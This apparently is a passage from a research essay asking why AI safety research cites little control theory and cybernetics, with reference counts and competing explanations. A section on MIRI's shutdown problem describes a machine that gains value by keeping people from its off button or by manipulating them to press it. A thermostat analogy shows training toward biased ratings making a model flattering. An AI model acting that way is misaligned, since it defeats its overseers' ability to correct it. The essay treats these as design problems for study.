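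The six works, all in the 2016 list, date from 1988 to 2013. One is a book on H-infinity control, a method of designing a regulator for the worst disturbance it might meet. Two are about reachability, or which states a system can get to. The others cover detecting changes in signals, proving that aircraft controllers are safe, and keeping a noisy system inside a safe region. The five borderline works in that list are about a collision avoidance system, motorway traffic, safe tuning of robots, decisions under uncertain probabilities, and inverse optimal control, which is close to inverse reinforcement learning. Another reader might classify one or two of these differently.

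Both borderline works in the 2021 list are about systems. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* treats accidents as failures of control, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite it in their main text for the claim that about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions come early in development. They cite John Gall's *Systemantics*, a 1977 book on how systems fail, for the warning that the parts of a system tend to put their own goals first.

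Amodei and colleagues cite six works on control theory and also six on the statistical methods of econometrics, two each by Anderson and Rubin, Hansen, and Sargan. By that comparison, control theory did not fare badly in 2016. The 2021 list is harder to excuse, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not confine themselves to machine learning. They cite four works by Nassim Taleb, as well as Hume, Sidgwick and the moral sayings of a Roman slave. MIRI's list is the most inward-looking of the three. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published 14 of the 56 items itself. The rest are largely about logic, probability and decision theory, though they include the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and an essay by Edgar Allan Poe on a chess-playing automaton.

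Three documents are too few to represent the field, and these are not fully independent, since Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman helped write both of the later ones. The newest dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the count describes how the field began and does not show what its researchers cite now. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence and the International AI Safety Report of 2026 are the obvious documents to examine next. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report already had at least 590 references, so this would take some time.

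### An author who knew the literature

In 2012 Steinhardt and the roboticist Russ Tedrake published a way to bound the probability that a noisy system leaves a safe region within a given time. Steinhardt later helped write both the 2016 paper, which cites this work, and the 2021 paper, which cites no control theory.

He can hardly have forgotten the subject in between. A zero in the table therefore shows that the writers did not think control theory worth a reference, or did not think of it, when they described the problems for others to work on. It does not show that they were ignorant of the subject. One of the 2021 paper's authors could have taught it, but a student who took up AI safety through that paper would get no hint that control theory was relevant.

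"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is the best evidence that some safety researchers knew of relevant work in other fields. Amodei and colleagues begin their list of other groups working on related problems with the "cyber-physical systems community", which studies the safety of computer systems that act on the physical world. They praise its "impressive and successful effort" to prove mathematically that the American aircraft collision avoidance system is safe, but add that it had not done much with modern machine learning, where such proofs are often not feasible. They therefore had a reason, right or wrong, for not relying on this work.

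### Concepts without the citations

Ideas from the feedback and control literatures appear in AI safety papers much more often than citations to those literatures do. In discussing safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues consider having a person check every risky action before a learning machine takes it, but object that the machine may need to act too often for this, or "too fast for humans to judge". Wiener had made that argument in 1960. They do not cite him, but they and Hendrycks and colleagues both cite the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which quotes him. The quotation is shortened and omits the point about speed, so anyone who knew Wiener only from that paper would have had to work it out again.

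Hendrycks and colleagues mention feedback loops several times. Their main example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to market movements, set off a loop, and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Everything they call a feedback loop is a hazard of this kind, known in the 1940s as positive feedback. They do describe negative feedback, in which a person watches the system and overrides it when it goes wrong, but under the heading of monitoring. They want detectors that catch most problems and raise few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms stop responding. A control engineer would call this a sensor problem and would also ask two questions that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, namely how late the reading arrives and how strongly the operator reacts to it.

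They also write that machine learning systems often show properties of "self-organizing systems", such as abilities that emerge spontaneously. That phrase was the title of conferences that cyberneticists attended in the early 1960s. The two references given for it are a paper on the language model GPT-3 and one on image recognition.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* has a section on how to design a machine that treats itself as possibly flawed and so lets people correct it, a property MIRI calls corrigibility. The simplest version of this design problem is the shutdown problem, in which the machine should shut down when someone presses a button but should have no reason to cause or prevent the press.

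Suppose, for example, that the machine expects 10 units of value from finishing its task. If shutting down is worth 0, it gains 10 by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If its designers make shutting down worth 12, it gains 2 by getting someone to press the button. The machine is indifferent only if shutting down is worth exactly 10. If the task then goes better and the machine expects 11, shutting down has to be worth 11 too. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed making this adjustment automatic, an idea called utility indifference. MIRI considered it a partial solution.

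MIRI's shutdown problem is about feedback, because the person at the button measures what the machine does and corrects it. But little in the standard control literature would have solved it, because that literature mostly deals with systems like autopilots, which don't try to disconnect the sensors used to correct them. H-infinity control comes closest, since engineers can treat the disturbance as an opponent in a game, but this opponent usually pushes the system off course rather than tampering with the regulator. MIRI therefore lost little on this problem by not citing control theory, though control theory might have helped more with the question of how quickly a person has to press the button.

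### Which methods they use

Safety researchers use one part of control theory all the time, because reinforcement learning grew partly out of optimal control. Amodei and colleagues suggest using unlabelled data to make better "Bellman updates", but cite nothing by Bellman. They also propose testing their ideas on Barto and Sutton's old task of balancing a pole on a cart. By 2016 Bellman's method was part of machine learning, and researchers could use it without knowing where it came from. The count above misses all knowledge of this kind.

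They also point to methods that control engineers developed separately from reinforcement learning. The clearest example is reachability analysis, which they recommend for a learning machine with a cautious backup policy. The machine may take any action as long as the backup policy can still bring it to safety afterward.

Suppose a learning program is flying a drone, which is falling at v metres a second, and a backup controller can slow it by a metres a second every second. The drone then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If the backup takes d seconds to react, and the speed stays the same meanwhile, the drone falls another v·d metres first. The backup must therefore take over no lower than

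h = v²/(2a) + v·d

With v = 10 and a = 5, the limit is 10 metres if the backup reacts at once and 15 metres if it takes half a second. At 20 metres a second, the same delay gives a limit of 50 metres. Above the limit, the program can experiment freely, even by diving at the ground. Reachability analysis finds limits like this for systems with more variables and harder equations.

Reachability methods give a usable answer to the old question of delay, in a form that would suit an AI system with a human or automatic overseer. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet combined these methods with ways of detecting when a learned model is unreliable. They knew of these methods but did no reachability calculations themselves, though one would not expect such calculations in a research agenda. Their only mention of H-infinity control is a remark that it "seems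 related" to limiting exploration.

Machine learning researchers outside AI safety have begun to study whether learning remains stable when a model's predictions change the people or things it predicts, which is a control engineer's question. Rodemann and Bailie list several papers on it published since 2021. A search for safety researchers who use control methods could start with the people who cite those papers.

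### Complaints of neglect

The position paper *Out of Control* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that alignment needs formal control theory. It blames the present state of alignment research on two shortcomings: too little of the work is formal, which makes it hard to compare results or borrow techniques from related fields, and there is no settled way to combine different safety methods in one system. It proposes an "Alignment Control Stack", a scheme of layers that shows where in an AI system each method acts, with optimal control theory as a cornerstone.

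This complaint is mainly about methods, and better citation would not resolve it. Optimal control is also an odd foundation for alignment, because it leaves open Russell's question of whether the objective is the right one. The paper calls for guarantees that hold "under well-defined assumptions" about what the AI system can do and how it might work against its overseers. Doyle's 1978 result, that an optimal controller can become unstable when its model is slightly wrong, is a reason for caution about such guarantees, since nobody has a model of a language model as good as an engineer's model of an aircraft.

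*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) is milder. It observes that control engineers have adopted methods from AI, and proposes that AI engineers borrow from control theory and its safety analysis in return. But it uses "AI safety" mostly to mean assurance, or showing that a system such as a self-driving car is safe enough to use. Alignment researchers use the term more broadly. A search for papers that mention both "AI safety" and "control theory" would therefore exaggerate how much alignment researchers know about control theory, because it would pick up many papers by control engineers about cars and robots.

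System safety engineers, who study how accidents arise from whole systems of machines, people and rules, have a different objection. Raji and Dobbe (2023), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the vocabulary of AI safety with real incidents. They found that it covered a range of the problems, but that a fuller account would have to include the social setting as well as the machine. Better knowledge of gain and delay would not remove this objection, because there may be no feedback loop to analyse. For example, a hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic program may have nobody assigned to report the program's mistakes.

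Wang and colleagues direct their complaint at people who build agents, some of whom may never have thought about AI safety. They draw on one cybernetic work that Western accounts often leave out, *Engineering Cybernetics* by the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who asked how to make a reliable system from unreliable parts. They think language models are unreliable parts of this kind. One fault they describe is "feedback blindness", in which a model repeats its earlier plan after a tool has reported that the plan failed. Engineers deal with this by writing programs that return the tool's result to the model and make it respond. Engineers developed these programs by trial and error, so they can evidently find a feedback loop useful without having read any cybernetics.

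None of these writers has measured how much AI safety researchers neglect the feedback and control literatures. Their judgement may be right, but someone who writes a paper arguing that a field needs control theory is not neutral about how much of it the field already has.

### In the other direction

It is also unclear how much control and system safety engineers read about AI safety. On 24 June 2016, within days of the release of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an engineer shared a link to the paper on a system safety mailing list, in a message titled *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety* (Petras, 2016). The message shows that the paper reached the list, but not whether anyone on it changed their work.

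Teaching materials add a little more evidence. *Safety*, a set of lecture slides from 2022, covers the 2016 paper and the alignment problem in the same lecture as hazard analysis, the engineer's procedure for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Students were meant to learn how to apply hazard analysis to systems with AI in them and to know its limits. Hazard analysis is a different skill, though, from working out whether a feedback loop is stable. The reading lists of courses that train people specifically for AI safety research would be better evidence, and the same counting rule would be easy to apply to them.

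## Explanations for the gap

If the critics are right that AI safety researchers make too little use of work on feedback and control, the split between cybernetics and AI is one possible cause. Safety researchers may also have missed control theory because of their backgrounds, or because machine learning researchers in general read little old work. Control theory may fit alignment problems badly. The poor reputation cybernetics had by the time AI safety research began may also have contributed.

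### The case for the split

In the strongest version of this explanation, university departments passed the split on to their students. McCarthy and his colleagues gave their subject a new name, artificial intelligence. People who used the name gathered in computer science departments, while people who worked on feedback stayed in electrical engineering. Each department taught its own subject, so a student of AI could finish a doctorate without ever working out when a feedback loop becomes unstable. Those students became the next generation's professors, and AI safety recruited from among their students, who could not use the literature on feedback because they had never been shown it.

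Nobody in this account has to suppress anything. A subject that drops out of one generation's courses tends to be missing from the next.

The writers who come closest to this argument each make part of it. Rodemann and Bailie blame the fate of cybernetics for the slow return of feedback to machine learning, but they are not writing about AI safety. Varshney describes the separate departments and conferences. *Out of Control* and Wang et al. both complain of neglect but don't blame the split. The *You On AI Encyclopedia*, an online reference page, makes the boldest version of the argument, saying that AI "systematically excluded" cybernetics at Dartmouth. This is wrong as stated, because Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow all attended.

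| Link | Best evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI took a separate name | McCarthy's 1988 review | A recollection, 33 years later |
| The fields settled in separate departments | Newell and Varshney | Varshney relies partly on Newell |
| Students met only one of the two subjects | Varshney on his own courses | One student, on the engineering side |
| Later AI researchers did not know the material | Rodemann and Bailie on learning theory | Reinforcement learning kept part of control theory |
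| Safety researchers came from among them | Individual careers | Some founders came from elsewhere |

One link in this explanation is that AI students were not taught control theory. Varshney's education shows the reverse, an engineer who was taught little AI. He took a degree in electrical and computer engineering with a minor in computer science. He writes that a class in discrete mathematics was "the furthest I got into the study of symbolic systems", and that he first saw perceptrons presented formally when he sat in on a machine learning class as a doctoral student. Old course catalogues would be a better test, because they list what a computer science degree required in 1970 or 1990.

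*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, disputes that the fields separated cleanly. It describes cybernetics and AI as "closely intertwined" by the 1960s, citing, among other examples, a cart that James Adams used to study whether someone on Earth could steer a rover on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, so Adams was studying the old problem of delayed feedback. McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford later took over the cart. One robot is weaker evidence than Newell's account of whole departments, but it suggests that people who built robots had more contact with control engineers than people who wrote theorem-proving programs did.

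### Recruits from elsewhere

The last step in this chain is the weakest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces the AI safety paradigm to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", and says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical agenda. Bostrom is an academic philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that became MIRI, is self-taught. Both could have missed control theory without being taught by AI professors who left it out.

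Other recruits came through online forums and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Those with degrees in philosophy or pure mathematics would probably not have studied control theory even if the Dartmouth workshop had never taken place.

People on the forums had some exposure to control theory. The AI Alignment Forum carries a post titled *What is control theory, and why do you need to know about it?*, whose writer evidently expected many readers to be unfamiliar with the subject.

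In a discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objects to the idea that error-correcting code could keep an AI system uncorrupted more or less forever. The commenter says that safety researchers with backgrounds in pure mathematics or physics make this mistake more often because they lack a practical understanding of such code.

A simple code shows why the idea is tempting. Store each binary digit three times and take a majority vote. If each copy goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability

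3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001 that is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100 million. But the calculation assumes that the original was right and that the copies fail independently. If the designers stored the wrong goal, every copy contains it. A fault in the program that counts the votes can also produce the wrong result, however many copies there are.

The complaint is an impression, and the commenter admits not checking the background of the person they were replying to. It fits the recruitment explanation better than the one based on the split, since the commenter blames physics and mathematics degrees. It does not rule out the split, though, because information theorists, who study such codes, mostly worked alongside control theorists in electrical engineering.

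### Little old work of any kind

Machine learning researchers may neglect Wiener simply because his work is old. Some safety researchers use Bellman's method without citing him, an example of what sociologists of science call obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source.

This explains missing citations better than missing knowledge. A student who learns Bellman's equation from a recent textbook misses only some of its history. The loss of Wiener's argument about delay is more serious, because later writers usually leave the argument out when they quote the passage.

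If this were the main cause, early AI literature should be missing too, but MIRI's agenda cites the Dartmouth proposal. A fairer test would count references to Newell, Simon and Minsky alongside those to Wiener and Ashby in a much larger set of papers. If both groups are cited equally rarely, the split between the two fields explains little of the gap.

### Problems that do not fit

Classical control theory assumes that someone can measure the error and has a usable model of the system. Alignment researchers often have neither. To see what happens without a good measurement, take the regulator that subtracts k times the error, and let its sensor read too high by a fixed amount b:

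x(t+1) = x(t) − k·(x(t) + b)

For any gain between 0 and 2, the loop settles at x = −b. If a thermostat reads 3 degrees too high, the room ends up 3 degrees too cold. The gain affects how quickly the loop settles, but not where. In alignment, the sensor might be a group of people who rate a model's answers and slightly overrate flattery. Steering the model more effectively toward high ratings would then make it more reliably flattering.

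Nobody can find the bias b from the thermostat's readings alone. Each reading is x + b, and the correction changes it by −k·(x + b), so two rooms with different biases but the same first reading will give the same readings forever. Control engineers call such a quantity unobservable and have a standard test for it. Control theory can therefore show that a plan to find the bias from the ratings alone must fail, but it cannot supply the second source of information that the plan needs.

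*Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey, similarly objects that output controllability, the ability to bring a system's output to any chosen value, is not enough for safety because people often choose unsafe things. It distinguishes a machine that obeys a request literally from one that applies common sense and one that tries to infer what the person intended. An autopilot that holds a set course is the literal kind. Yet the survey defines safety as staying within a desired part of the system's possible states, as a control engineer might for an aircraft.

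The worked example in *Out of Control* has the same difficulty. Its author, Elija Perrier, treats a model's weights as the state and each training update as the control, then penalizes the size of the update and the distance from a target set of weights. With one weight and equal penalties, this is the x² + u² problem again, and the best gain is 0.618. But someone has to supply the target, which is the weights of a well-behaved model. Anyone who knew those weights could use them directly, without control theory. Perrier fairly calls this a toy model, but finding that target is a large part of the alignment problem.

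Perrier also answers several objections. One is that people cannot write down their values precisely enough. He replies that this problem affects every method that optimises something, and that control theorists have tools for performing well in the worst case. The first point is true but gives no reason to prefer control theory. The tools help only if the designer included the relevant error among the cases considered, and a designer who had thought of flattery could already have corrected the ratings.

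Perrier has a better answer to the objection that AI systems are too complex, which is that engineers often use approximate models and plan only a short way ahead. Exact calculations soon become impossible as variables are added. If two AI systems interact and an engineer divides each variable into ten values, three variables per system give a million combinations to evaluate, and ten per system give 10²⁰. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Perrier concedes that "considerable resource and tractability difficulties may remain".

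The fit is better for systems that keep learning after release or redesign themselves. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), a blog essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI), argues that good initial training will not be enough for these systems and that people will have to keep correcting them. It holds that control theory handles exactly this kind of problem. If each revision shifts a system's goal by 1 unit in the same direction, the total shift after 100 revisions is 100. If an overseer removes half of the existing shift each time, the total never exceeds 2. Even this crude correction helps a lot, but only if the overseer can measure the shift.

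Some writers deny that there is much neglect to explain. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) claims that the dominant model of AI safety descends from Wiener, because training on human ratings reduces the deviation between a system's output and a reference, as a regulator does. This claim is doubtful, since two methods can be alike without one coming from the other. The paper also argues that approving the present behaviour of a system that modifies itself does not guarantee that its next version will be safe. This is sound, but it calls for repeated correction, which control theorists already study.

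*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, says that AI safety research "relies heavily" on many fields, including economics, control theory and cybernetics. It gives only one reference for control theory and one for cybernetics, which is little evidence of heavy reliance on either.

A poor fit between control theory and AI safety problems would explain why people who know the theory, such as Steinhardt, do not always use it. Even Wang and colleagues, who are strong supporters of cybernetics, say that its contributions to safety and alignment are "architectural rather than value-theoretic". But a poor fit cannot explain why anyone would ignore delay when designing human oversight, because control theory suits that problem well.

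### The name cybernetics

Cybernetics had so few followers by the late 1980s that a young machine learning researcher had little to gain from citing work under that name. This could explain why safety agendas cite no cybernetics, but it doesn't explain the gap with control theory, which most of the complaints are about and which never lost its standing among engineers. The poor reputation of cybernetics may also be partly a result of the split, because the field might have kept its standing if AI had stayed part of it.

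### Tests

The explanations overlap, but they do not predict quite the same things:

| Explanation | Who should know more about control theory | What else should be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The split | People trained in electrical engineering, or where cybernetics kept its standing | Only the fields on the far side of the split |
| Recruits from elsewhere | People with any engineering degree | Practical engineering in general |
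| Little reading of old work | No particular group | Old work of every kind |
| A poor fit | No clear prediction, but those who know it should seldom use it | Nothing in particular |
| A bad name | No particular group | Work that calls itself cybernetics |

If the split alone explained the gap, safety researchers should know fields that had no part in it. They seem to know some economics, judging by the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and the econometrics cited in the 2016 agenda. This is some evidence that the split explains the gap.

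Complaints that AI safety neglects other fields weaken this explanation, and ethics is the clearest example. *Mind the Gap!* says that researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify and use benchmarks in place of ethical criteria. If a field that began with philosophers can neglect ethics, having the right people at the start does not guarantee that later researchers will use their subject. Raji and Dobbe's complaint about the missing social setting is weaker evidence, because safety engineering of Leveson's kind is itself close to control theory.

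Specialists in almost any subject can complain that outsiders neglect it, so such complaints are weak evidence. A comparison of economics, law, safety engineering and control theory would need the same measure for each field, such as the share of safety papers that cite it compared with the share of other machine learning papers that do. There is too little evidence about law to draw a conclusion.

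Neural networks descend from the cybernetic side of the split, so they allow another test. If the split caused the gap, safety researchers who work on neural networks should know more control theory than those who work on logic. The reference counts are inconclusive, since only one of the two machine learning agendas cites any control theory. Researchers could also have adopted McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron without learning the theory of feedback.

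Timing is a more promising explanation. In 2018 Varshney called the reunion of symbolic AI with the descendants of cybernetics "near-complete", and *When control meets large language models* says that work joining control theory and language models has sped up since 2023. If old boundaries between fields caused the gap, it should now be shrinking. Repeating the reference count with agendas from 2025 and 2026 would show whether it is.

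If the split explains the gap, research should also differ in countries where cybernetics kept its standing. The best-documented case, the Soviet Union, does not support this explanation. Vapnik and Chervonenkis studied under a leading Soviet cyberneticist, but the learning theory they founded is mostly static, meaning that the learner's predictions do not affect the data it sees next, which Rodemann and Bailie find surprising. The case suggests that even people trained by cyberneticists will leave out feedback when that makes their problem easier.

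Wang and colleagues, who work in Singapore, Hong Kong and Shanghai, provide a hint in the other direction. They take Qian Xuesen's *Engineering Cybernetics* as a model for the science they want. Qian published the book in New York in 1954, before he returned to China, so American researchers could have read it as early as anyone. This fits the idea that the standing of cybernetics matters more than access to its texts. But this is one paper, chosen because it is about cybernetics, so it cannot show that safety researchers in China generally know more about feedback. Testing that would require comparing papers on similar topics from several countries.

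### How safety researchers were trained

Surveys or interviews about training would directly test the last step in the chain, but neither *Out of Control* nor Wang and colleagues cite any. Individual careers give mixed evidence. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, trained as a physicist, while his co-author Steinhardt had already published on control.

A useful survey would ask which courses people took, because a computer science degree may not include control theory. It should also include a short problem, such as deciding whether a feedback loop with a delay will settle, since people can forget a course or learn the subject without taking one.

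Even a good survey would leave part of the question open. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 of 100 safety researchers trained in AI and 40 came from elsewhere, and that 80 per cent of each group do not know control theory, which is 48 and 32 people, or 80 in all. Suppose also that without the split only half of the AI group, or 30 people, would not know it. The split then explains 18 of the 80 cases, or a little under a quarter. If all 100 had trained in AI, it would explain 30 of the 80.

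A survey could supply every number in this calculation except the half, which describes a history that did not happen. The closest evidence may come from universities that put both subjects in one department, as MIT and Berkeley have long done with electrical engineering and computer science. If the separation of departments matters, safety researchers from MIT and Berkeley should know more control theory than those from universities that kept the subjects apart. Steinhardt fits this prediction, since he wrote his 2012 paper with Tedrake, who teaches at MIT. Varshney also did his doctorate at MIT, in the group of the control theorist Alan Willsky, and recalls never thinking of himself as an AI researcher there.
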